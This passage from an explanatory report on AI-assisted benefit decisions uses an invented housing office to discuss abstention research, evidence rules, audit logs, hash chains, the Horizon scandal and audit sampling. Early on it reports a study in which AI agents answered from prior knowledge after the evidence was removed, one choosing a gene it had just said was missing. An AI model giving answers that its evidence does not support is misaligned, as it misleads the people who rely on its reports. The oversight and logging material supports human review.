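The average increase across all eight models was only 5.05 points, and the increase was statistically significant for just Astra and Fable. Some of Astra's many abstentions were probably sensible, because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question should abstain in both versions. When Astra answered, it was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 38 per cent for the others. The test also differs from an incomplete housing file because Wilcox and colleagues removed an answer option rather than evidence. No Arctic expert checked the questions.

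Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave AI agents biological data and 18 questions about it, then repeated the questions with the relevant data deleted or reversed. Agents built on Claude models answered 95 per cent correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data at all. In one run, the researchers had deleted the correct gene from the data. The agent reported that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left".

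Only 41 per cent of the Claude agents' answers were correct on the original data, changed or carried a warning when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. On ten questions about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58 to 93 per cent, which suggests that the agents had been relying on prior knowledge. A housing model could similarly fill in a plausible wage from an applicant's job title, and its answer might be right even though the file would not support it.

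### Training a model to abstain or selecting its answers afterwards

A developer can train a model to abstain, or can let it answer every question and then withhold its least confident answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches at matched coverage, meaning that both gave answers to the same share of questions.

They also separated the benefit of better answers from the benefit of choosing better what to withhold. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and a method declines 200, of which 150 would have been wrong. The remaining 150 errors among 800 answers give an error rate of 18.75 per cent. If training also corrects 40 more answers than it spoils, the rate falls to 13.75 per cent. The general formula is:

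error rate = *r* / *c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

Here *r* is the original error rate and *c* is coverage. *A* is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the answers given, and *D* is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the example, *A* is 0.05 and *D* is 0.75.

The strongest training method Zhang and colleagues tested, TruthRL, normally gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the trained model had answered the questions it declined, it would have been wrong on 84.3 per cent of them. Selecting answers from the untrained model by semantic entropy did equally well, at 84.6 per cent, while selecting them by token probabilities reached only 59.5 per cent. TruthRL's remaining advantage, which Zhang and colleagues put at about 5 percentage points, came from better answers.

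They then trained models only to answer accurately and used a probe to select the answers. At the same coverage, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from the one reasoning model in the test. On the other two models, the combination did worse than TruthRL by an average of 0.3 points.

External selection also makes coverage easier to change than retraining with a different reward does. Under TruthRL's scoring, a model with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer when *p* is above 0.5. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 should raise that threshold to 0.75, and lowering the reward to −0.5 should lower the threshold to 0.25. In one test with these three rewards, however, coverage was 76.7, 78.1 and 79.1 per cent. The spread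 was below 5 points in eight of nine settings. Retraining the housing model with a different reward might therefore hardly change how many cases caseworkers receive.

Training for accuracy sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less useful, especially for Llama, although a refitted probe was affected less. The office would therefore have to recheck its cut-off whenever the supplier updated the model. The experiments used small open models that answered factual questions from memory, so they do not show that a probe would detect a missing payslip.

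### A third answer learned in training

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes EvaluatorDPT, a model that combines trained abstention with outside thresholds. It assigns probabilities to YES, NO and TBD (to be determined). Its training examples are mostly pairs of sentences in which the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a sentence saying that a manager approved one new project does not establish that the manager approved all of them, so the right output is TBD.

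The organisation sets the thresholds outside the model, so it can require a higher probability for YES without retraining. If the thresholds are recorded, a reviewer can later check them separately from the model.

On 44,597 test items, the model was right 82.6 per cent of the time. The right output was TBD for 14,064 items, and the model gave it for 11,192 of them, a recall of 79.6 per cent. It gave TBD 14,070 times in all, so its precision, the share of those outputs that were right, was also about 79.6 per cent. F1 combines the two:

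F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for TBD was 0.7956. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 would give an F1 of 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.55. But F1 treats an unnecessary deferral and an unsupported decision as equally bad, which the housing office would not. The model answered YES or NO to 2,872 items that lacked enough evidence, about one in five. The 1,729 it wrongly marked YES had an average confidence of 0.74, so a modest confidence threshold would not stop many of them.

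As printed, the threshold rule can accept an output that misses its own threshold, because it returns the most probable output whenever any output reaches its threshold. Suppose approval requires a probability of 0.95, and a recommended refusal requires only 0.40 because a reviewer will check it. If the model gives approval 0.55 and refusal 0.42, only refusal passes, but the rule returns approval because it is more probable. The office should require the chosen output to pass its own threshold.

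Chandrasekaran works for a company, Simple Machine Mind, and both designed and evaluated the model. The paper compares it with a version forced to answer YES or NO, which necessarily scores zero on TBD. It includes no comparison with a separately trained model that uses a threshold to decide when to abstain. The model reads at most 128 tokens at a time, far fewer than a tenancy agreement contains.

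### Evidence rules for job interviews

An organisation can also define what evidence a decision needs and have ordinary software apply the definition. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this on job interviews for software engineering, customer support and operations. Each question assessed one skill against three criteria. For each criterion, a language model classified the applicant's answer as one of three kinds of evidence:

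- Positive evidence shows that the applicant meets the criterion.
- Negative evidence explicitly describes seriously poor practice.
- Insufficient evidence establishes neither.

An applicant who doesn't mention testing a repair has given insufficient evidence about testing, while one who says "I never test small repairs" has given negative evidence. A system that gives both a low score would treat the first applicant's omission as evidence against them.

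Software then checked that the passages the model quoted appeared in the answer. The system recommended not advancing the applicant if there was verified negative evidence on any criterion, and recommended advancing them if there was verified positive evidence on all three. Otherwise it deferred.

The last check tested whether recommendations were stable across different wordings of the same answer. Each answer had a standard, a conversational and a concise version. If an AI annotator judged that all three had the same meaning, the system deferred all three unless they received the same definite recommendation. If the meanings differed or the annotator was unsure, each version kept its own result.

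Alsayed compared this integrated system with simpler ones on 216 held-out answers. The scoring-only system gave each criterion 1 to 4 points, advanced applicants who averaged at least 3, rejected those who averaged 1.5 or below and deferred the rest. The evidence-aware system used the three kinds of evidence without the later checks. Disagreement is the share of definite recommendations that differed from a reference decision.

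| System | Coverage | Disagreement | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 62 |
| Evidence-aware | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) | 16 |
| With quotation matching | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) | 21 |
| Integrated, with stability check | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) | 32 |

The scoring-only system had the lowest disagreement, but it also deferred almost twice as many answers as the integrated system. Because the systems were not compared at the same coverage, the table can't show which one was better at choosing what to defer.

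Quotation matching changed little, since only six of 648 assessments failed it. A genuine quotation may still not support the conclusion. For example, an answer may contain the words "I helped the customer" without showing that the applicant solved the problem.

The stability check withheld 11 more recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference. Those ten came from five groups in which the system had advanced two wordings and deferred the third, while the reference would have advanced all three. The check withheld both recommendations in each group because of the one deferral. Deferring only the third wording would have kept all ten. The check had looked more useful in an earlier validation round, where 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld had disagreed with the reference. A real applicant gives only one answer, so an employer would also have to produce the rewordings itself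 and make sure they kept the meaning.

The reference decisions are a weak standard. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the answers, models from the same family produced most of the annotations behind the reference decisions, and no independent human expert checked those decisions. Alsayed intended 72 of the 216 answers to lack sufficient evidence, but only 22 of the reference decisions were deferrals. So at least 50 of the 72 received a definite reference decision, either because the generated answers contained more evidence than intended or because the annotator overlooked what was missing. If the annotator and the tested system made the same mistake, it counted as agreement.

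Alsayed, the sole author, works at Ducaltus, a London company, and is also affiliated with the University of Leicester. He or she does not claim that the integrated system is better overall or that its recommendations predict performance at work. The paper's rule for negative evidence would also need a human review gate in the housing office, where the system may not refuse anyone, even on the basis of a verified quotation.

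### A correct label can still be an unauthorised act

*Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a model interpreted data correctly and whether it had enough evidence to act. In the study, agents combined records from two collections of brain scans of people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. In one table, a column named "Dx" contained diagnosis codes, but nothing recorded whether 0 or 1 meant schizophrenia. An agent that merged the data anyway would be acting on a guess, even if it guessed correctly.

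For each of 230 decisions, an agent proposed a label and chose to accept the mapping, attempt a repair, abstain or pass the case to a person. The researchers ran the cases with and without an earlier proposal for the agent to check.

| Model and information | Label agreed with reference | Action agreed with reference | Proposed an unsupported commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, proposal hidden | 85.7% | 40.9% | 37.8% |
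| Gemma 4, proposal shown | 87.0% | 83.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 3, proposal hidden | 60.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3, proposal shown | 72.6% | 37.4% | 35.2% |

Gemma's label accuracy barely changed, while its agreement on the action doubled. Qwen improved on both labels and actions, but it also tried to commit without sufficient evidence more often. Anyone who checked only the labels would have missed the change in Gemma and thought Qwen had become safer.

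A separate program decided whether each proposal could take effect. It blocked Gemma's interpretation of the diagnosis column in one collection because the evidence for it was unresolved, which left all 157 rows without a usable diagnosis. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues bypassed the block, the interpretation matched the diagnosis label in use for every row. The block had withheld usable data without preventing an error. It still followed the rule, because the documented evidence did not establish what each code meant.

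The researchers used their own rules to set the reference decisions, so agreement shows that a model's answers are consistent with those rules, not that they are true. Each of the two small models also ran only once per condition. The difference between consistency and truth also matters for the applicant who helps at her sister's café. If the model records her café income as zero and she is in fact unpaid, its label is correct, but the office's rules still require someone to ask her before the system approves the claim.

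## What must an audit log record, and why should anyone trust it?

Suppose the housing office refuses an application in March and the applicant appeals in September. By then the office may have changed its model, thresholds and reviewers, so the appeal depends on what the office recorded in March. The audit log must contain enough to explain the decision, and the applicant needs a reason to believe that nobody has altered the log since.

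### One refusal, field by field

In this invented entry, the applicant is a bus driver. The model estimates his average pay at slightly above the limit and recommends refusal, and a reviewer agrees. For each field, the last column gives a question that the office could not answer without that field.

| Field | What the office recorded | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | Twelve payslips and a tenancy agreement, which the applicant uploaded on 2 March | Did the model read what the applicant sent? |
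| Model and prompt version | Model 4.2, prompt 31 | Which other applicants might the same fault affect? |
| Output and confidence | Refuse; monthly income €2,340; score 12; confidence 0.97 | Did the model make the mistake, or did a person? |
| Threshold and policy version | Recommend refusal below 30; policy 7, which the director signed on 1 February | Was the system within its authority that day? |
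| Rule that triggered review | A person decides every proposed refusal | Why did this case go to a reviewer? |
| What the reviewer saw | The recommendation and the payslips for January to June | Could the reviewer have noticed the mistake? |
| Reviewer's identity | Reviewer 17 | Did this person have the power to refuse? |
| Action | Approved the refusal unchanged | Did the reviewer accept, change or reject the proposal? |
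| Reasons | "Average pay over limit" | What did the reviewer think justified the refusal? |
| Time | Opened at 10:02, decided at 10:06 on 3 March | Did the reviewer have time to read the file? |
| Final effect | Letter sent at 11:30; no payment | Did the office do what the reviewer had approved? |

On appeal, the driver points out that he worked overtime from July to December and that the office's rules exclude overtime. The entry shows that the model counted it and that the reviewer never opened the payslips that listed it. The office can now pay him, look for other applicants whom version 4.2 assessed, and ask why the reviewer spent four minutes on a file that should take 20. If the log held only "refused, 3 March", the office could correct his case but would not know whether the model, the reviewer or the documents caused the error.

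The log has to keep a copy of the screen the reviewer saw, or at least a list of the documents the reviewer opened. Developers can easily forget to record this, because the software assembles the screen from several databases and discards it afterwards.

### Replaying a decision and reconstructing it

Replaying a decision means running the same model on the same input to check that it gives the same output. To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer must establish what the system and the people knew and did, in enough detail to judge whether the decision was sound. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, observes that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to reconstruct it. Replaying a Robodebt calculation would have produced the same unlawful debt. Replaying the bus driver's case would count his overtime again without showing that the rules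 exclude it.

With a language model, even a replay may fail. The model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two runs can diverge at an early word and reach different conclusions. Developers can make it always take the most probable token, but small differences in arithmetic remain. Computers round their results, so the order of addition can matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if it adds from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. A server may change the order of its sums depending on how many other requests it is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows. The supplier may also have updated or withdrawn the model by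 September.

The office should therefore store the output itself, with the full prompt and settings, rather than rely on generating it again. New runs cannot establish what happened in March, but they can show whether the recommendation was fragile. It was if the model recommends refusal in 13 of 20 runs on the driver's file and approval in the other seven.

### Six properties of a decision record

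Solozobov's schema for recording a decision has six groups of fields, and the bus driver's entry has something in each.

| Property | What it captures | In the bus driver's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | The data available at the time | The payslips and where they came from |
| Decision logic | The rules or model that produced the result | Model 4.2 and prompt 31 |
| Decision boundary | The threshold that turned a result into an action | Refusal below 30, under policy 7 |
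| Quality indicators | Signs of how reliable the result was | Confidence of 0.97 |
| Human override record | Whether a person intervened | Reviewer 17's approval |
| Temporal metadata | The order of events and protection against tampering | The times, and a hash (explained below) |

One of Solozobov's examples shows why the threshold should be recorded. A bank's system gives a payment a fraud score of 0.72, just below the review threshold of 0.75, so the payment goes through and later proves fraudulent. An investigator who has both numbers can ask whether the model scored the payment badly or the bank set the threshold too high for that type of payment.

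Solozobov also rated how many of the six properties different designs record without extra work. A system of fixed rules records five, a model combined with rules records three, and a model with a human reviewer records one. A network of AI agents that delegate tasks to one another records none. The model with a reviewer scores lower than the one with rules because a rule has an explicit threshold, whereas a reviewer's reasons go unrecorded unless the reviewer is required to record them. The housing office has a model, rules and reviewers, so it would have to add several fields to its log. Solozobov, an independent researcher, based the ratings on an analysis of the designs and did not test them on working logs.

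A full record can also contain wrong data. In another of Solozobov's examples, a payment would score 0.85 on up-to-date data but scores only 0.62 because the customer's history is stale, and it passes without review. The log correctly records what the system received, so the entry looks like that of a harmless payment. To find the error, someone has to compare the input with its source, which is why the office's log must name the source. Solozobov also acknowledges that the record alone cannot show whether a reviewer exercised real judgement or treated the review as a formality.

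### Legal findings and missing conversations

An accurate log may still not settle a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for yes-or-no findings about particular events. The record must identify which legal category an event belongs to and contain the relationship between events that the answer depends on.

| Finding | What a bare log contains | What it also needs |
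|---|---|---|
| Was a person able to stop the refusal? | The letter went out at 11:30 | Someone with the power to stop it had the case, and enough time to act, before 11:30 |
| Was the reviewer's authority valid? | Reviewer 17 approved the refusal | When the office granted that authority, what it covered and whether the office had revoked it |

The category matters when the log uses the software's own terms. If an application lapses because the applicant missed a deadline, the log may record "status: closed". Someone who searches for refusals will miss this case, even though the applicant gets no money.

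Janssen's test is close to a truism, since nobody can settle a question from a record that omits the facts that decide it. It is still useful for designing a log, because the designer can start with the findings an appeal may require and work back to the fields. Janssen claims only that the two features are necessary, and a record with both can still be false or incomplete. In a planned experiment, which has no results yet, panels of experts would try to answer such questions from a bare log, from a log with links between events, or from one that also has legal categories. Janssen accepts that the test would be false or trivial if the experts with the bare log did as well as those with the fullest record.

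*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that ordinary logs leave out the exchanges between the person and the model. Suppose the reviewer had asked the model whether the driver's pay included overtime, and it had wrongly answered no. A log of inputs, outputs and errors might show only a recommendation and an approval, so the reviewer would look careless even though she had relied on the model's wrong answer.

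The paper's proposed schema would record:

- when authority passes between person and system
- the system's declared role and the role it actually played
- the points at which a person exercised oversight
- attempts to repair a misunderstanding
- signs of what evidence an answer relied on
- who owned the final decision

The paper concludes that ordinary logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 of the AI Act in high-risk work shared between people and AI. That is an interpretation, because Article 12 does not specify most of the fields a log must contain. The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal in 2024 held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about a fare refund. Neither example measures how much the extra fields would help an investigator.

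### What logging cost one company

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a start-up that makes training and support software for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. The company's products are not high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case later ones were.

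Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs, outputs and steps of language-model applications. The work took about 32 person-hours over two working days. They ran into a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer then allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was close. Developers valued the tool because customers' error reports had often been incomplete, and an engineer said the team could now trace what had happened.

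The log records which customer organisation used the software but not which person, so it can't identify who checked an output. To identify reviewers, the company would have to change how users log in and how the software records their actions, which Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn might conflict with privacy. The AI Act expressly requires reviewers' identities only for remote biometric identification, so the law may never oblige the company to make this change. A housing office with the same log could not tell whether one reviewer or twelve had approved the refusals.

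The 32 hours covered only installation, not storage, maintenance or time spent reading the log. The company's developers supported logging because it helped them find faults, but they rated formal documentation for auditors as having little value. An office that wants good logs should therefore make them useful to caseworkers too, for instance by showing why a case came back.

### Hash chains

Even a good record is weak evidence if its keeper can change it without being noticed. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character almost certainly gives a completely different hash. Finding different data with the same hash is impractical.

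*aiAuthZ*, a system for controlling which tools AI agents may use, chains its log entries together in this way. *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes each entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, content of entry *n*)

Here H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. Real SHA-256 hashes are 64 characters long when written out, but the invented ones below have four.

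| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Model recommends refusal | 3f9a | 7c1e |
| 502 | Reviewer 17 approves after 4 minutes | 7c1e | b208 |
| 503 | Letter sent | b208 | 51dd |

Suppose a manager changes "4 minutes" to "24 minutes" in entry 502 after the driver appeals. A program that recalculates the entry's hash now gets e94c, which does not match the stored b208. If the manager replaces b208 with e94c, entry 503 still has b208 as its previous hash. Correcting entry 503 changes its own hash, which entry 504 stores, and so on. The manager can hide the edit only by recalculating every later hash, which changes the last one in the log, known as the head.

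A person who controls the whole log can do that in seconds. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening tool for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges this about its own log. It adds that someone can also cut entries off the end without breaking the chain, because the start of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. On its own, a chain therefore catches only accidents and unskilled tampering. To detect tampering by the log's keeper, someone outside the office needs a copy of the chain's head and the number of entries.

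### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking one entry in a simple chain can mean recalculating a very large number of others. A Merkle tree shortens the work by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. For four entries, with *h*₁ to *h*₄ as the hashes of their contents:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

head = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

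To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the office gives the driver's lawyer the entry together with *h*₁ and *h*₃₄. She hashes the entry to get *h*₂, calculates *h*₁₂ and then the head, and compares the result with the head that the office published earlier. She does not have to read anyone else's file. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes, whereas a chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

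The office can also use the tree to prove that it has only added to the log. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains this with a log that grows from three records to four. The head for three records was H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃). An auditor who kept that head asks the office for *h*₁₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, then checks that the first two give the old head and that all three give the new one. If both match, the first three records have not changed.

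These proofs are only as reliable as the outsider's copy of the head. An office could send the head each evening to the ombudsman, to a court or to a service that signs and dates it. Certificate Transparency uses public logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates, which browsers rely on to identify sites. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), someone with a signed timestamp from a log can later demand proof that the log contains the entry, and failure to supply that proof is evidence that the log is not operating correctly.

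The witness must be independent of the people whose records are in question. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a system's operator also controls the log, people still have to trust the operator. If the log moves to a cloud company, the applicant has to trust that company instead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, whose integrity checks would be of little use in a dispute with Amazon. Several witnesses also need to compare their copies, because a dishonest office could show one history to the ombudsman and another to the court. Somebody also has to ask for the proofs and check them, or tampering will stay hidden.

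### Missing and false entries

Even an intact chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If a technician runs a script that sends 40 refusal letters without writing to the log, the chain shows no gap because it never included those entries. The office can reduce this risk by letting the executor, the program that sends letters, act only after the log has stored an entry. It should also compare the log with a record the housing software does not control, such as the print room's count. If the print room posted 1,540 refusals and the log contains 1,500, the office has to explain the other 40.

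False entries are harder to find. If two reviewers share a password, the log may attribute one reviewer's approval to the other, and the chain will preserve that mistake. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for auditing AI-assisted work, therefore assumes that people and software recorded events honestly. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) notes that a valid digital signature shows who signed a record, but not that the record is true or includes every relevant fact.

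An outside witness also can't prove that someone changed entries added since it last received a copy of the log's head. If the office sends the head once a month, its administrator can rewrite up to a month of entries before anyone holds evidence against the change. Sending a copy every evening reduces that window to a day.

### Horizon: when records become proof

From 1999, British Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company that became Fujitsu Services. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded that the subpostmaster make it up, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

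Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire. In 2004 Horizon showed shortfalls he couldn't explain, and he called the helpline repeatedly. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court ruled against him. Because he had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove they were wrong, but he lacked the technical records and expertise to do so. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

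More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and some went to prison. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters had little means of finding such evidence. The Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining the more detailed audit data that Fujitsu held.

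The High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

Hash chains would not have exposed the bugs, because they would have preserved the wrong figures along with the right ones. They might have exposed later edits to an entry if someone other than Fujitsu had held the chains' most recent hashes. Investigating a remote insertion would have required a reliable record of who made it. Above all, the subpostmasters needed access to the detailed data and the list of known faults, and they needed a court that treated the accounts as a claim to test.

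If the housing office's log indicates that the driver never uploaded his July payslip, the office should likewise treat that as a reason to investigate. He may have a screenshot of the upload, or other applicants may have lost files on the same day. An appeal officer should be able to get the full entry and any fault reports for that version of the software.

### Privacy, access and retention

A log with enough detail to answer every question about the bus driver would contain his pay, his address, his landlord's name and perhaps a payslip deduction that reveals a debt or trade union membership. Copying this into the log creates a second store of personal data for the office to protect. The log usually needs only a reference to each document and the document's hash, while the documents stay in the case file.

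Someone who obtains the hash of a monthly income can recover the figure by hashing the few thousand plausible incomes and seeing which one matches. The office can prevent this by appending a long, secret random number to the figure before hashing it.

Reviewers also have an interest in privacy. A log of the time they spend on each file can help an investigator find rushed decisions, but a manager can use it to rank staff by speed, which would give reviewers a reason to rush. The office could give managers team averages and let auditors see individual times only for a stated purpose. It should also log the auditors' access. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Chappidi and colleagues which found that record-keeping for accountability can raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance.

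Different people need different parts of the record. A developer needs the prompt and error messages, and an auditor needs the policy version and the reviewer's authority. The driver needs the reason he was refused, the evidence behind it and a way to challenge the decision. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what an agent did, but only one clearly described how an affected person could contest it. They chose the documents for their detail and did not inspect the systems, so unpublished appeal procedures may exist.

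Deleting an old entry to remove personal data would break the links that follow it in the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the personal content and calculating the chain from hashes of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The remaining entry still proves that a decision took place and what its outcome was.

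Nobody can reconstruct the decision after such an erasure, so the housing office must keep the content while an appeal is still possible. It should put individual entries on hold when an appeal or investigation begins. It also has to delete any table that links old case numbers to names.

### Checks that run over the log

With 10,000 applications a month, nobody will read the log from start to finish. A program can compare its fields with the director's table every night and report each breach of authority. Two rules would cover much of the housing office's risk:

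- **Refusals:** for every refusal letter, the log must contain an earlier approval of that exact proposal by a reviewer who had authority to refuse at that moment, with no change to the file between the approval and the letter.
- **Automatic approvals:** for every payment that started without a reviewer, the file must have passed the check for missing evidence, and the score must be above the cut-off in the policy that the director had signed by that date.

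The refusal rule would catch a letter sent because a gate had failed open, and an approval by a reviewer whose authority had expired the day before. It would miss the technician's 40 unlogged letters unless it started from the print room's list instead of the log. It should also count closed and lapsed applications as refusals.

The rule for approvals would catch a technician who lowered the cut-off from 90 to 80 without the director's approval, because the first payment to an applicant who scored 84 would appear in the next morning's report. But the check must read the cut-off from the director's signed table. If it reads the software's current settings, the technician's change will also lower the cut-off used in the check, and the payment will pass.

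Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose similar checks for code written by AI agents. Their rules compare recorded fields to check, for example, whether the record names an owner, the model is on an approved list and a person reviewed the work. A missing record counts as a failure, so an agent can't pass by leaving no evidence. They describe the design but don't report its use in practice. They also note that comparing fields can't determine whether a change meets a requirement written in prose. Similarly, a rule in the housing office can detect that the box for reasons is empty, but it can't check whether a written reason makes sense.

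*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that looks for gaps in compliance with the AI Act, also checks for faults in the log itself. It flags missing fields, retention periods under six months, manual or partial logging, and entries with no link to a system version. A log can pass these checks and still record unlawful decisions.

In Australia, a rule checked nightly might have caught the unlawful automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments. It would have flagged the first one if, after the law changed in 2022, it had required a recorded human decision before each cancellation. But the agencies that forgot to update the software could have forgotten to update the rule too. The housing office should make its legal team responsible for the rules and have it confirm them whenever the law or the director's table changes.

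## How much evidence justifies letting the system act without review?

A nightly check of the log can show that every automatic payment followed the director's table, but not that the applicants were entitled to the money. The housing office approves 6,000 applications a month without human review. To decide whether that should continue, the director needs to know how many of those approvals are wrong, which she can't learn from ordinary casework.

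### Why the office doesn't see its own mistakes

The office's own decision affects whether it later learns of a mistake. Tenants who receive too much allowance rarely complain, so the office learns of a wrong approval only if somebody checks it. If the office wrongly refuses a tenant, the tenant may appeal or may just move away.

Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court wants to know whether a defendant would return for trial if released, but nobody finds out if the judge keeps the defendant in custody. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem for machine learning in 2017. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a closely related problem in medicine, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. If only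 selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease, the results can misrepresent the accuracy of a cheaper test.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. Statistical corrections exist, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the problem is worse if the decision-maker knew something that is not in the records. For example, a caseworker may have opened a file because a landlord telephoned. If nobody recorded the call, no statistical correction can adjust for it.

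The office also learns late whether the system was right. If it checks a tenant's income with the employer and the reply takes two months, its newest evidence in September is about cases from July.

### Why reviewing doubtful cases isn't enough

Suppose caseworkers find that the model would have been wrong about 300 of the 1,000 applications it leaves to them each month. They would find the same 300 errors whether 60 or 600 of the 6,000 automatic approvals were wrong, because they don't review those approvals.

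The office can estimate the error rate among automatic approvals with diagnostic audits, which are independent checks of randomly chosen cases. If each of the month's 6,000 automatic approvals has a 1 in 60 chance of selection, an auditor receives about 100. Selection doesn't depend on the model's score or anyone's suspicions, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate among all 6,000. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from auditing in which the model's predictions affect which cases are chosen, and therefore the evidence used to evaluate the model.

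The auditor should not see the model's answer and needs evidence the model lacked, such as the employer's pay records. The office also has to finish every audit it starts. If eight of 100 employers never reply and the office drops those cases, the sample is selective again, because one of those employers may not exist.

### How many audits are enough?

If the office audits 300 approvals and finds no errors, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is at most about 1 per cent. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent.

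Stricter limits need many more audits, even if none of them finds an error:

| Highest acceptable error rate | Audits needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a good system can easily fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 audits is only 22 per cent.

When the audits do find errors, the office can use the Kullback-Leibler bound. This is based on a measure of how far the observed error rate, *q*, is from a supposed true rate, *p*:

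kl(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

The measure is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The more audits there are, the less likely it is that luck alone explains a given gap. The bound is the highest true rate that would still have a reasonable chance of producing so few errors. At 95 per cent confidence, with *n* audits, it is the value of *p* above *q* for which:

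*n* × kl(*q*, *p*) = ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0

With no errors in 300 audits, the Kullback-Leibler upper bound on the error rate is again 1.0 per cent. One error raises it to 1.9 per cent, and three raise it to 3.1 per cent, although the observed error rate is then only 1 per cent. A standard exact calculation would give 2.6 per cent for three errors, but it assumes that every case has the same chance of being wrong. The Kullback-Leibler bound also works when that chance varies between cases, and it then limits the average.

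The figures hold for one category of case and one sample size, both chosen in advance. An office that keeps auditing until the result looks good enough will sometimes stop after a lucky run. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) warns that guarantees for a fixed sample need not hold if the results determine when the auditing stops, and recommends methods designed for continuous checking. It also acknowledges that experts' checks can be wrong. If the housing office's auditors miss 30 per cent of errors, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is at most about 1.4 per cent (1.0 per cent divided by 0.7).

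### An allowance for old evidence

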